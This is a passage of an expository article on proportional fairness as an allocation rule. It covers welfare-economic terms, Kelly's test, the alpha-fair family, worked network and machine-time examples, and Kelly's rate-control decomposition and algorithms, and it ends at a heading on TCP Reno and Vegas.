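# Proportional fairness as a default rule for allocation, and what it implies for who is selected

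## Sharing a scarce good: the terms needed

Proportional fairness is a rule for dividing a scarce good among people or network users who would each like more of it. An allocation satisfies the rule when no possible change to it would produce percentage gains and losses that add up to more than zero. Engineers named the rule in the 1990s, in work on communication networks, and it became a standard way of sharing mobile capacity. Researchers have since applied it to machine learning and to proposals for deciding who receives a loan or a job interview. It is the α = 1 case of alpha-fair allocation, a family of rules whose parameter α sets how much weight the worse-off receive.

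Other values of α balance the total benefit and the position of the worst-off differently, which raises the questions of why proportional fairness became the default and whom it favours. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, call it "something of an industrial benchmark" and find that it often selects a larger share of a disadvantaged group than of everyone else. A rule that engineers adopted for bandwidth may therefore amount to a preference for one group when a bank or an employer uses it. Answering both questions requires a few terms, most of them from welfare economics.

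### Utility, feasibility and efficiency

Utility is a number for how well off a person or user is under an allocation. The choice of number depends on the problem. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, list common choices such as the quantity of the good itself, the money it brings in or, in health care, years of life adjusted for their quality. Where each extra unit of the good is worth less than the one before, they suggest a utility function that flattens as the amount grows. Often the number is only a proxy for how well off someone is. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, study which households with solar panels should cut their output when the local grid cannot carry it all. Nobody can directly measure what a kilowatt is worth to a household, so they use the power the household generates or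 exports.

A person's baseline utility is their utility if they receive nothing. It need not be zero, because an applicant the bank turns down may still have savings and a place to live, and a household whose panels the operator switches off can still buy power.

An allocation is feasible if the supply and any other limits permit it. For the solar households, those limits are voltage, line current, transformer capacity and what the panels can produce at that moment. For a bank, they are its budget and the risk it can bear.

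A feasible allocation is Pareto efficient when no other feasible allocation makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Matt and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong without this condition. One setting of the grid gives two households utilities of 2 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 1. The first is better for one household and no worse for the other. But an operator who minimised the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, would choose (1, 1), whose index is 0, over (2, 1), whose index is 1/3, and so discard power to make the utilities equal.

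Efficiency alone does little to determine who should get what. Moulin points out in *Cardinal Welfarism* that giving everything to one person is typically efficient. When people divide a single good that everyone wants more of, every division that uses up the supply is efficient.

Ranking the efficient allocations requires a further standard. This literature uses a social welfare function W, a formula that combines everyone's utilities into one score, and choosing W is an ethical decision. If person i receives the amount d_i and gets utility U_i(d_i) from it, the task is to find the feasible amounts that maximize W(U_1(d_1), …, U_n(d_n)).

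However, no choice of W accounts for every ethical claim. In *Fair Distribution*, Moulin retells an old story about a flute and four children. One child has far fewer toys than the others, one cleaned and repaired the flute, one has a father who owns it, and one is the flutist. A social welfare function can account for the lack of toys and the pleasure that good playing brings, since both affect utilities. It cannot account for past work or ownership unless they change how well off somebody is. Anyone who thinks that effort or property should decide the allocation will find every alpha-fair rule incomplete.

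### The two extreme rules

Two workers share one hour of a machine. The faster worker produces 10 units an hour and the slower worker produces 1. Each worker's utility is their own output, and both baselines are zero.

Suppose first that the aim is to maximize total output. The faster worker produces ten times as much per minute, so they get the whole hour, and the outputs are 10 and 0.

Max-min fairness gives absolute priority to the worst-off by making the smallest utility as large as possible. If the faster worker has a fraction x of the hour, the utilities are 10x and 1 − x. Raising x increases the first and decreases the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at x = 1/11. The faster worker gets about five and a half minutes and the slower worker gets the rest. Each produces 0.91 units, so the total drops from 10 to 1.82.

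Moulin considers people who differ only in how productively they turn a good into utility, with diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit adds less utility than the last. He shows that equalising utilities gives the larger share to the less productive, as compensation, while maximising total utility gives it to the more productive. The two rules conflict because of that difference in productivity. If everyone draws the same utility from the same holdings, still with diminishing returns, the rules coincide, an observation Moulin credits to Mill. Both then level people's holdings as far as the supply allows.

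Changing the slower worker's speed in the machine example shows what is uncomfortable about each rule. If that worker produces 9.9 units an hour instead of 1, maximising the total still leaves them with nothing, but at 10.1 they would get the entire hour. If they produce only 0.01 units an hour, max-min fairness gives them nearly all of the hour, and the faster worker gives up almost 10 units so that both can end up with about 0.01.

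An extreme rule is sometimes plainly right. Moulin imagines five boats about to sink and a rescuer who can reach only one. Few people would hesitate to send the rescuer to the fullest boat, which is what maximising the total recommends. In much ordinary rationing, though, no extreme rule is plainly right. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, give the case of a disaster that brings down the power grid. Crews that restore the most households quickly will start in the cities, and rural customers may then face very long blackouts. Traffic signals that minimise total delay can hold drivers on a side street for an impractically long time. Favouring the worst off can also go too far. In health care, expensive treatment for a few gravely ill patients may use up money that would have spared thousands a less serious disease. The paper's guiding intuition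 is that those in greatest need should have some priority, "but not at unlimited cost".

Moulin's example of a shared radio shows what a rule between maximising total utility and max-min fairness might do. Suppose 100 people share a common room and each likes exactly one of five stations, with 60 liking one station and 10 liking each of the other four. Maximising the total plays the popular station all day, and max-min fairness gives every station a fifth of the time. Proportional fairness, which is equivalent to maximising the product of everyone's utilities, gives each station a share of the day equal to its share of the listeners, so the popular one gets 60 percent and the others get 10 percent each. Many people will find that sensible, but infinitely many rules lie between the two extremes, and wanting a compromise is not enough to choose among them.

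### A common unit and a common zero

The machine example depends on an unstated assumption that a unit of each worker's output is worth the same. Suppose instead that the faster worker produces form letters, the slower worker produces finished reports, and somebody judges a report to be worth 20 letters. The slower worker now produces the equivalent of 20 letters an hour, against the faster worker's 10. Maximising the total gives the slower worker the whole hour, and max-min fairness gives the faster worker two-thirds of it, although the machine and the workers are the same as before. Comparing one person's gain with another's requires a common unit, and changing that unit can reverse the answer.

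The choice of zero matters in a different way. If the outputs are as in the original example but the slower worker begins with 3 units in stock, the total is still largest when the faster worker has the whole hour, because adding a constant does not change where a sum peaks. Max-min fairness now requires 10x = 3 + (1 − x), where x is the faster worker's share of the hour, so that share rises from 1/11 to 4/11. If both workers began with the same stock, neither allocation would change. A rule based on percentage gains is sensitive even to an equal shift for everyone. A rise in utility from 1 to 2 is a gain of 100 percent, but if the scale starts ten units lower, the same rise runs from 11 to 12, a gain of about 9 percent.

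The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sorts rules by the comparisons they require. Max-min fairness requires only comparisons of who is worse off than whom. The sum of utilities requires a common unit but not a common zero. Rules that apply a power function to each person's utility before adding, so that gains to the worse-off count for more, require both a common unit and a common zero. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, count the choice of a ratio scale for well-being, one with a true zero, among the normative choices behind the standard version of such a rule. Proportional fairness is a partial exception because it needs a zero for each person but no common unit. As Moulin notes, multiplying one person's utility by a constant does not change how allocations rank by the product of utilities.

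Another of Moulin's examples, the siting of a public facility along a street, shows how much the result depends on where zero utility is set. A resident's utility falls with distance from the facility. If utility is simply minus the distance, the product multiplies negative numbers and is useless for ranking sites. One fix is to count utility as 1 minus the distance, on a street of length 1. Another is to set each resident's zero at the worst site for that resident. If there are two homes, at 0 and 0.6, the product is largest with the facility at 0.3 on the first scale and at 0.5 on the second. On either scale, the total is the same at every site between the two homes.

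Economists have made more progress on finding a common unit of utility than on finding a common zero. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) starts from cases in which receiving t more of some good, such as money, always raises anyone's utility by exactly t, so the good supplies a common unit. The paper extends this idea from physical goods to any suitable family of transfers that can be described without mentioning anyone's preferences. Such a unit fixes each person's utility only up to an added constant, so it yields no common zero. Where several units qualify, utility totals calculated with different units will generally rank the options differently, and choosing between the units requires some outside reason.

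The zero, then, usually depends on a judgment about what counts as gaining nothing. Matt and colleagues doubt that a kilowatt is worth the same to every household, so instead of using a common unit, they measure each household's gain from a fallback, as a fraction of the most it could gain. If the fallback is no generation, two households with identical panels may generate the same amount, even if one uses more power at home. If the fallback is each household's own demand, the one that uses more may also generate more. The formula is the same in both cases, and the grid operator has to justify the choice of fallback.

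### Amounts and places

Machine time, bandwidth and money are divisible, so giving one person a little more means giving another a little less. A place is indivisible, so a person either gets one or does not. Moulin puts seats in a lifeboat, organs for transplant and admission to a college in this second class. Some goods can be treated either way. In one version of Chen and Hooker's mortgage example, the bank sets an amount from zero to what the applicant requested, and utility is that amount times the probability of repayment. In another version, the bank accepts or rejects the applicant, and an accepted applicant has a utility of 0.75 if she would repay and 0 if she would default.

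To model the allocation of places, Chen and colleagues describe each person with two numbers. The baseline utility b is what the person has if rejected. The selection benefit a is what selection adds, so a selected person has a + b. This benefit can be negative, as when a borrower fails to repay a mortgage and loses the home. With m places and n applicants, an allocation is a choice of m people. Small transfers are impossible because a place, such as an interview, can't be divided. A lottery can spread the chance of a place, but some applicants will still not get one.

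Suppose that the two workers cannot split the hour. Their baselines can then determine whom max-min fairness selects. With baselines of zero, the possible outcomes are (10, 0) and (0, 1), with the faster worker's utility first. The smallest utility is zero either way, so max-min fairness gives no reason to choose between them. If the faster worker instead has a baseline of 5 and the slower worker a baseline of 1, selecting the faster worker gives (15, 1) and selecting the slower one gives (5, 2). Maximising total utility would select the faster worker, by 16 to 7. Max-min fairness would select the slower one, because the smallest utility would then be 2 rather than 1.

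Proportional fairness uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero and below, so Chen and colleagues assume that everyone's utility is positive, whether or not they are selected. They note that one can shift the whole scale upwards if necessary. This shift does not affect a ranking by total utility, but it can change who is selected under proportional fairness, which compares percentage changes in utility.

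## Proportional fairness as the case α = 1 of alpha-fair allocation

### Kelly's test

Frank Kelly, a mathematician at Cambridge, introduced proportional fairness in 1997, in a paper about charging for network traffic. He defined it by a test that compares an allocation with every feasible alternative. Let x_i be person i's utility under the allocation, and let y_i be the same person's utility under an alternative. The allocation x is proportionally fair if every x_i is positive and, for every feasible y,

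(y_1 − x_1)/x_1 + (y_2 − x_2)/x_2 + … + (y_n − x_n)/x_n ≤ 0.

Each term is one person's gain or loss as a fraction of what that person has now. Each term equals y_i/x_i − 1, so the test requires the ratios y_i/x_i to average no more than 1.

An allocation passes this test exactly when it has the largest possible sum of logarithms, provided that any mixture of two feasible allocations is also feasible. Machine time and bandwidth usually meet that condition.

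Suppose first that x passes the test. For every z above −1, log(1 + z) is at most z, because the curve touches the straight line at z = 0 and lies below it everywhere else. Setting z = (y_i − x_i)/x_i makes 1 + z equal to y_i/x_i, so the inequality becomes

log y_i − log x_i ≤ (y_i − x_i)/x_i.

Adding this up over everyone shows that moving from x to y raises the sum of logarithms by at most the total of the fractional changes. That total is zero or negative, so no feasible y has a larger sum of logarithms than x.

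Now suppose instead that x has the largest sum of logarithms, and let y be any feasible allocation. Moving a small fraction t of the way from x to y gives person i x_i + t(y_i − x_i). The slope of log x_i is 1/x_i, so the sum of logarithms changes by approximately t times the sum of the terms (y_i − x_i)/x_i. If those terms added up to more than zero, a small enough step would increase the sum of logarithms, but x already has the largest one. So they add up to zero or less, and x passes.

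The sum of the logarithms of the utilities is the logarithm of their product, so this allocation also maximizes the product of utilities. There is only one such allocation. If two different ones tied, a half-and-half mixture of them would score higher than either, because the logarithm is concave.

The condition about mixtures fails for indivisible places. In the earlier example, where one of two workers had to take the whole hour, the possible utilities were (15, 1) and (5, 2). Moving from the first to the second gives proportional changes of −2/3 and +1, which sum to +1/3. Moving back gives +2 and −1/2, which sum to +3/2. Neither outcome passes Kelly's test, but the first has the larger product of utilities, 15 against 10, and so the larger sum of logarithms. When the good is a place, proportional fairness therefore has to mean the largest sum of logarithms, which is how Chen and colleagues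 use the term when they study who is selected.

### The two-link network

Network researchers often illustrate the rule with a small example. *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness* (Massoulié, 2007) presents it with two links and three types of user. Each link can carry one unit of data per second. One long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries one short flow that uses no other link. A flow's utility is its rate. If the long flow has rate x, each short flow can have a rate of up to 1 − x.

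If the long flow gets rate x and no capacity is wasted, each short flow gets 1 − x, and the total is x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x. The total is therefore largest when the long flow gets nothing and each short flow gets 1. Max-min fairness gives each flow 1/2. Proportional fairness maximises log x + 2 log(1 − x), whose slope, 1/x − 2/(1 − x), is zero at x = 1/3, so the long flow gets 1/3 and each short flow gets 2/3.

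The max-min allocation fails Kelly's test. Moving from 1/2 each to 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 cuts the long flow's rate by a third and raises each short flow's rate by a third, so the proportional changes sum to +1/3. The allocation with the largest total also fails, because the long flow starts from zero and any positive rate is an infinite proportional gain.

Suppose the long flow gains d from the proportionally fair allocation and each short flow loses d, so that both links stay full. The long flow's proportional gain is d/(1/3), or 3d, and each of the two short flows has a proportional loss of d/(2/3), or 1.5d. The proportional changes therefore sum to zero for any d. Returning to the max-min allocation, for example, gives changes of +1/2, −1/4 and −1/4.

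For this reason, the test must require "zero or less" rather than "less than zero". Kelly first wrote the strict inequality, under which this network would have no proportionally fair allocation, and later corrected it. The sum of logarithms does distinguish the tied allocations, since the product of the three rates is 4/27, or about 0.148, at the proportionally fair allocation and 0.125 under max-min fairness.

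According to *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* (Mo and Walrand, 2000), it is controversial which allocation is fair in such a network. Max-min fairness gives every flow the same rate, but the long flow then uses half of each link, or one unit of capacity in total, while each short flow uses half a unit. Under proportional fairness, the long flow uses a third of each link and each short flow uses two-thirds of one, so all three use the same total capacity. There is a reason to prefer max-min fairness if one cares about what users receive, and proportional fairness if one cares about how much of the shared resource each of them uses.

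The gap between the two rules widens as the long flow crosses more links. Massoulié and Roberts (2000), in *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic*, work out the case of L links in a row, each with one short flow. Max-min fairness still gives every flow 1/2, while proportional fairness gives the long flow 1/(L + 1) and each short flow L/(L + 1). With nine links, the long flow gets a tenth and each short flow nine-tenths. The total throughput is 8.2, compared with 5 under max-min fairness and a maximum of 9.

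The rules also respond differently to crowding. Virtamo's lecture notes, *Fairness*, give formulas for any number of flows on each route. Suppose that one link has four short flows, the other has one, and a single long flow crosses both. Under max-min fairness the long flow gets 1/5, because only the busier link limits it. Under proportional fairness it gets 1/6, because it competes with all five short flows. Adding a second short flow to the quieter link would leave the long flow's max-min rate unchanged but cut its proportionally fair rate to 1/7.

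All these figures assume a fixed set of flows that always have data to send. Massoulié and Roberts find that, in this kind of network, proportional fairness does better when the flows are fixed, but max-min fairness is preferable when transfers begin at random times and end once the document has arrived.

### The alpha-fair family

Mo and Walrand generalised Kelly's test by dividing each person's change by x_i^α instead of x_i. An allocation passes the new test if, for every feasible y,

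(y_1 − x_1)/x_1^α + … + (y_n − x_n)/x_n^α ≤ 0.

They proved that it passes exactly when it maximises the sum of f(x_i), where

f(x) = x^(1−α)/(1−α) if α is not 1, and f(x) = log x if α = 1.

The reasoning for logarithms applies to f as well, because the slope of f is 1/x^α. Mo and Walrand also allow a separate weight for each user, and the alpha-fair rule is the case where all the weights are equal.

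The general alpha-fair formula would divide by zero at α = 1. Xie and Weber (2016) point out in *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff* that subtracting a constant removes this problem without changing which allocation is best. The function becomes (x^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α), which economists call isoelastic utility, and it approaches log x as α approaches 1. For x = 2, it equals 0.718 at α = 0.9 and 0.696 at α = 0.99, while log 2 is 0.693.

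The parameter α sets the rate at which one person's gain offsets another's loss. Chen and Hooker show that if one person has utility u_j and a worse-off person has u_i, a small gain to the worse-off person offsets a loss to the better-off one that is (u_j/u_i)^α times as large. If one person is twice as well off as the other, a gain of one small unit for the worse-off person offsets a loss of one unit for the other at α = 0, two at α = 1, four at α = 2 and 1,024 at α = 10. The rate equals the ratio of the two utilities only at α = 1, where a 1 percent gain for one person offsets a 1 percent loss for anyone else.

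At α = 0, f(x) is x, and the rule maximises the total. At α = 2, f(x) is −1/x, so the rule minimises the sum of 1/x. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) explains that in a network, 1/x is the time it takes to send a file of unit size at rate x, so engineers call this case minimum potential delay fairness. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) also associates α = 2 with how TCP, the protocol that regulates most Internet traffic, shares bandwidth. As α grows without limit, so does the exchange rate in favour of the worse-off, and Mo and Walrand prove that the allocation approaches the max-min allocation.

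In the two-link network, setting the slope to zero gives (1 − x)/x = 2^(1/α), so the long flow's rate is 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)).

| α | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (largest total) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 (minimum potential delay) | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| infinity (max-min fairness) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

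The total usually falls as α rises, and people often describe α as setting the trade-off between efficiency and fairness. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026), for example, presents the family as a continuous range between the two. However, Xie and Weber cite work that found networks in which raising α does not lower the total. In the simplest case, where several connections share a single link, Mo and Walrand note that every α above zero gives them equal shares. The choice of α matters when raising one person's utility takes more from the others than raising another's does, as with the long flow.

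In 1997, Kelly connected proportional fairness to max-min fairness with a different family of functions, −(−log x)^α, for rates below 1. Like the alpha-fair family, it gives the logarithm at α = 1 and approaches max-min fairness as α grows, but the allocations in between differ. At α = 2, the long flow gets about 0.43 under Kelly's family and 0.41 under the alpha-fair one. Kelly's functions also depend on the unit of measurement, because log x is negative only when x is below 1, whereas the alpha-fair allocation stays the same if everybody's utility is measured in kilobits instead of megabits.

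The same formula underlies a measure of inequality that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970. His index, as *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) describes it, runs from 0 when an allocation is completely fair in the max-min sense to 1 when it is totally unfair. To see the connection, take any allocation and find the amount e that would give the same alpha-fair score if everybody had exactly e. At α = 1, e is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n utilities. Atkinson's index with parameter α is 1 − e/m, where m is the ordinary average, and rearranging gives

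e = m × (1 − Atkinson's index).

A higher alpha-fair score always means a higher e. An alpha-fair rule therefore maximises average utility after a deduction for inequality, and α determines how large the deduction is.

In the two-link network at α = 1, the allocation with the largest total has an average of 0.667, but its index is 1 because one flow has nothing, so e is 0. Max-min fairness has an average of 0.5 and an index of 0, so e is 0.5. Proportional fairness is slightly less equal than max-min fairness, with an index of 0.048, but its average is higher, at 0.556, so e is 0.529. Minimising the index alone would again give equal rates and could waste capacity, as minimising the Gini index did in the solar example. Maximising e avoids this waste because raising one person's utility without lowering anyone else's always raises e.

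### Dividing the hour on the shared machine

The machine example from the previous section shows more directly what is special about α = 1. Suppose person i produces r_i units an hour and has the machine for a fraction t_i of the hour, with the fractions adding up to 1. Person i's utility is r_i t_i, and everyone's baseline is zero. The alpha-fair rule maximises the sum of (r_i t_i)^(1−α)/(1−α).

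At the best division, a little extra time must add the same amount to the score whoever receives it, or else it would pay to shift time from one person to another. Extra time for person i raises their output at the rate r_i, and each unit of output adds (r_i t_i)^(−α) to the score. The product of the two is r_i^(1−α) × t_i^(−α), and it has to be equal for everyone. Solving for t_i gives

t_i proportional to r_i^((1−α)/α).

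Output is r_i times this, so it is proportional to r_i^(1/α). For the two workers who produce 10 units and 1 unit an hour, the results are as follows.

| α | Exponent on r | Faster worker's time | Slower worker's time | Outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 54.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 9.09 and 0.09 | 9.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 and 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | −1/2 | 14.4 minutes | 45.6 minutes | 2.40 and 0.76 | 3.16 |

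Under proportional fairness (α = 1), the exponent is zero, so each person gets half the hour whatever they produce. The exponent is positive when α is below 1, which gives the more productive worker more time, and negative when α is above 1, which gives the less productive worker more.

Proportional fairness therefore avoids the awkward results that the two extreme rules gave when the slower worker's speed changed. Its allocation also doesn't depend on how many letters a report is judged to be worth, because that judgment only multiplies r.

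Proportional fairness gives people equal shares of the hour, so their outputs differ in the same ratio as their productivity. Anyone who thinks that productivity should affect the split, in either direction, will object. A manager who wants output will object that half the hour goes to someone who produces a tenth as much. A person who thinks that low productivity calls for compensation will object that the slower worker still ends up with a tenth of the other's output.

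The result also depends on the baselines being zero. Suppose each worker begins with half a unit of finished work, which would take the faster worker 3 minutes to make and the slower worker 30. Maximising the sum of logarithms now equalises each worker's machine time plus the time they would have needed to make their initial stock. The faster worker gets 43.5 minutes and the slower worker gets 16.5, since 3 + 43.5 and 30 + 16.5 are both 46.5. If each began with three units, the faster worker would get the whole hour. An equal baseline moves proportional fairness towards the more productive person because, starting from the same stock, a minute of machine time raises the faster worker's total by a larger percentage.

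Cayci, Gupta and Eryilmaz (2020), in *Group-Fair Online Allocation in Continuous Time*, derive the same time shares for a different problem. A client with a fixed budget of time hires freelancers from several groups, whose tasks differ in duration and reward. With equal weights, each group's share of the time is proportional to r^((1−α)/α), where r is its reward per unit of working time. In their simulation with two groups, maximising reward favours the more rewarding group, while proportional fairness splits the time equally.

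When groups get equal time, a group whose jobs take twice as long gets half as many. Whether the formula adds up individuals or groups can also matter as much as the value of α. Here it adds up groups, so a group of ten freelancers gets as much time as a group of a thousand unless the client weights the groups by size.

Devices that share a Wi-Fi channel take turns transmitting, and those with a poor signal transmit more slowly. Tan and Guttag (*Time-based Fairness Improves Performance in Multi-rate WLANs*, 2026, first presented in 2004) measured two devices uploading files, one at a nominal 11 megabits per second and the other at 1. The standard protocol gave both the same number of turns, so they had about the same throughput, roughly 0.67 megabits per second each, which is close to what max-min fairness would give. The slow device occupied the channel 6.4 times as long as the fast one.

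Two fast devices together reached 5.08 megabits per second, and two slow ones reached 0.78. If a fast and a slow device had equal airtime, the fast one would get 2.54 and the slow one 0.39, half of those figures. The total would be 2.93 instead of the 1.34 that Tan and Guttag measured. *Ending the Anomaly* (2017) notes that proportional fairness in a Wi-Fi network is equivalent to equal airtime.

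The slow device would lose about 42 percent of its throughput under equal time. Tan and Guttag argue that with equal time, each device would do as well as it would if all its competitors ran at its own speed, so nobody suffers from a neighbour's poor signal. They claim only that the network performs better, not that equal time is fairer than equal throughput, and the measurements support their claim.

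### Other ideas with similar names

Many other rules have "proportional" in their names. Mo and Walrand call every member of their family "(p, α)-proportionally fair", where p stands for the weights, although only the member with α = 1 and equal weights is Kelly's rule. In everyday use, dividing something proportionally among people often means dividing it in proportion to what they claim. If three people claim 5, 10 and 15 units of a supply of 12, that method gives them 2, 4 and 6. Proportional fairness gives each of them 4 if each person's utility is the amount received.

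In the theory of fair division, an allocation among n people is proportional if each person gets at least 1/n of the value they would place on having everything. This is a minimum guarantee that many different allocations can meet. When baselines are zero and mixtures are feasible, any allocation that passes Kelly's test is proportional in this sense. To see why, let V be person i's utility from having everything, and compare the allocation with one that gives everything to person i. Everyone else loses 100 percent, which contributes −(n − 1) to the sum of proportional changes, and person i's change is V/x_i − 1. The sum can be zero or less only if x_i is at least V/n. However, a proportional allocation can fail Kelly's test. In the two-link network, max-min fairness gives every flow half of what it could have alone, which is well above the required third, but it fails the test.

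Proportional representation requires each group's influence to match its size. Researchers who study clustering, the task of sorting data points into groups, often call a similar idea "proportional fairness". Cookson, Shah and Yu (2026), in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*, treat each of n data points as a person and form k clusters. One of their criteria, the core, requires that no group of at least n/k people would all be better off in a cluster of their own. This definition uses no logarithms. The name can mislead even within clustering. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) gives an example in which the field's version of proportional fairness fails a minimal condition for proportional representation.

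Kelly's rule is nevertheless connected to proportional representation when people divide a common budget. In the radio example, where each listener liked one station, maximising the product of utilities gave each station airtime in proportion to its listeners. A more general argument uses the ratio form of Kelly's test. Suppose a tenth of the population could spend a tenth of the budget in a way that left none of them worse off than under the proportionally fair division and some better off. If utility rises in proportion to spending, spending the whole budget that way would give each of them at least ten times their current utility, and some of them more. Their ratios alone would add up to more than n, so the average over the whole population would exceed 1 and the division would fail the test.

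Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, use this connection to design a voting rule. They adapt the network measure to elections in which voters only rank the m alternatives, so their utilities are unknown. A lottery over the alternatives could satisfy the test exactly if the utilities were known. Their rule achieves the best guarantee possible from rankings alone, which misses the test by a factor that grows like log m.

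A quota by population share differs from all of these because it starts from group membership. If 40 percent of applicants belong to a protected group, the quota sets aside 40 percent of the places for them. Cookson and colleagues describe a related requirement, equal representation of protected classes across clusters, as the most prominent of the other fairness notions in clustering. Proportional fairness ignores group labels and uses only each person's utility with and without the good. If all applicants had the same baseline utility and the same selection benefit, every way of filling the places would have the same product of utilities, including one that gave every place to members of a single group.

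## Its origin in rate control for communication networks

### Many senders and unknown utilities

In the 1980s, badly overloaded Internet links dropped packets, the small blocks in which data travel, so less data got through. Engineers called this congestion collapse. Van Jacobson responded with an algorithm that became part of TCP. Under it, a sender speeds up gradually until a packet is lost, takes the loss as a sign of congestion, and slows down. According to *Network Optimization and Control* (Shakkottai and Srikant, 2007), Chiu and Jain, who studied a single link, were the first to treat such algorithms as a way of dividing capacity among users.

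A whole network is harder to analyse because no sender sees much of it. Kelly (2003) points out in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* that a flow has no information about how many other flows share a link, or even how many links are on its path. An economist might want the rates that maximise the users' total utility, but nobody knows all the utility functions. An operator cannot tell how much a faster connection is worth to each customer, and customers may exaggerate if they expect a reward for it.

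### Kelly's decomposition

In a 1997 paper, Kelly showed how to maximise users' total utility without collecting their utility functions. Let x_i be user i's rate and U_i(x_i) the value of that rate to the user, in money. Each U_i rises with the rate, with diminishing returns. The system problem is to maximise U_1(x_1) + … + U_n(x_n) without exceeding any link's capacity. Kelly split it into one problem for each user and one for the network.

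Each user faces a price λ_i per unit of rate and chooses an amount w_i to pay per unit of time. Paying w_i buys a rate of w_i/λ_i, so the user maximises

U_i(w_i/λ_i) − w_i.

At the best payment, the slope of U_i equals λ_i, which means that a little more rate is worth exactly what it costs.

The network takes the payments as given and maximises

w_1 log x_1 + … + w_n log x_n

within the capacity limits. The result is weighted proportional fairness. It passes Kelly's test with each person's proportional change multiplied by their w_i, and equal payments give ordinary proportional fairness.

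Shadow prices connect the two problems. A link's shadow price is the rate at which the network's score would rise as the link's capacity increases, so it is zero on a link with capacity to spare. At the network's optimum, the slope of each user's term, w_i/x_i, equals the sum of the shadow prices along that user's path. If the network charges each user this sum, the slope of U_i also equals it. The allocation then solves the system problem, because no small shift of capacity between users could raise their total utility.

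The logarithm is part of the network's sharing rule and need not describe any user's utility. A user who pays w_i for a rate of x_i pays w_i/x_i per unit, and the network uses w_i log x_i because its slope equals that price. With another value of α, the network could still reach the same rates with suitable weights, but those weights would not equal the payments.

The two-link network, with one long flow across both links and one short flow on each, shows the difference. Suppose every user's utility from a rate x is 2√x. A user facing a price of λ per unit then does best to pay 1/λ. If each link's price is 1.118, the short flows' users pay 0.894 each, and the long flow's user, who faces both prices, pays 0.447. In this network, weighted proportional fairness gives the long flow a rate equal to its payment divided by the sum of all three payments, which is 0.2. This leaves 0.8 for each short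 flow. The short flows' users therefore pay 0.894/0.8 = 1.118 per unit, the price they had assumed, and no user has a reason to change their payment.

These rates maximise the total of the three utilities, at 4.47. Equal weights would give the long flow 1/3 and each short flow 2/3, for a total of 4.42. Kelly's theorem therefore supports maximising the sum of the logarithms of the rates, each weighted by the amount the user chooses to pay. It does not show that ordinary proportional fairness maximises total utility, unless the users would all choose to pay the same amount.

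*Utility Optimization in Congested Queueing Networks* (2009) explains that, under the decomposition, users need no information about the network beyond their price, and the network needs none about their preferences beyond their payments.

The theorem also assumes that users treat prices as fixed, and *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* restates Kelly's result with the condition that users are "non-anticipating". A user who buys much of a link's capacity might pay less to keep the price down, and total utility would then generally fall short of its maximum. Shakkottai and Srikant nevertheless describe the framework as "remarkably robust" to such gaming.

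A more basic objection is that payments reflect how much users are willing to pay, so a rich user's film may outweigh a poor user's job application. Kelly notes that the weights need not involve payment in a network of cooperative users, but somebody then has to decide how large each user's weight may be.

### The 1998 algorithms

An equilibrium is of little use if the network never reaches it. Suppose the three users above each start by paying 1, which makes each link's price 1.5. If they respond fully to that price, their payments fall and the price drops to 0.83. They then pay more, the price returns to 1.5, and the cycle repeats forever, although the rates stay at 0.2 and 0.8 after the first round.

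Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed two types of algorithm that adjust more gradually. In one of them, which they called the primal algorithm, links send warnings and senders change their rates:

rate of change of x_i = κ_i (w_i − x_i m_i).

Here, m_i is the sum of the congestion signals from the links on user i's path. A link's signal can be the proportion of packets it marks as a warning, which rises with the link's traffic. The sender then receives x_i m_i warnings per second. Each sender steadily raises its rate in proportion to w_i and lowers it in proportion to the warnings it receives. The constant κ_i sets how quickly it responds.

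The rate stops changing when x_i = w_i/m_i. This is the condition for weighted proportional fairness, with the signals acting as prices. A sender with weight 1 whose only busy link marks 2 percent of packets settles at a rate of 50. If its path has two such links, it settles at 25.

In the other type, the dual algorithm, links adjust their prices gradually. A link raises its price when demand for its capacity is higher than expected at the current price, and lowers it when demand is lower. Each sender immediately sets its rate to w_i/m_i, where m_i is now the sum of the prices on its path. Both algorithms settle at the same rates.

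The stability proof for the primal algorithm uses a score that can only rise. Take the weighted sum of logarithms and subtract a congestion cost for each link, where the slope of the cost is the link's signal. The slope of this score with respect to x_i is w_i/x_i − m_i. Multiplying it by the rate of change of x_i gives

(κ_i/x_i)(w_i − x_i m_i)².

The score's rate of change is never negative, so the score keeps rising until every sender's rate stops changing. The score has only one peak, so the rates converge to it from any positive starting point. Mathematicians call such a score a Lyapunov function. If users continually adjust their payments according to their own utilities, the rates converge to the point where total utility minus the congestion cost is largest.

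The result applies to a simplified network in which a congestion cost replaces a strict capacity limit, so the rates only approximate the solution of the original problem. Warnings in this network are also immediate, and traffic is a smooth flow. Kelly explains in his 2003 paper that delays and random fluctuations can each destabilise the equilibrium, which limits how strongly senders may respond.

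*Network Utility Maximization Revisited* (2016) calls the 1998 analysis "perhaps the first mathematical justification" for the kind of increase and decrease that TCP already used. It credits Kelly's two papers with establishing proportional fairness among network engineers.

### What TCP Reno and TCP Vegas do
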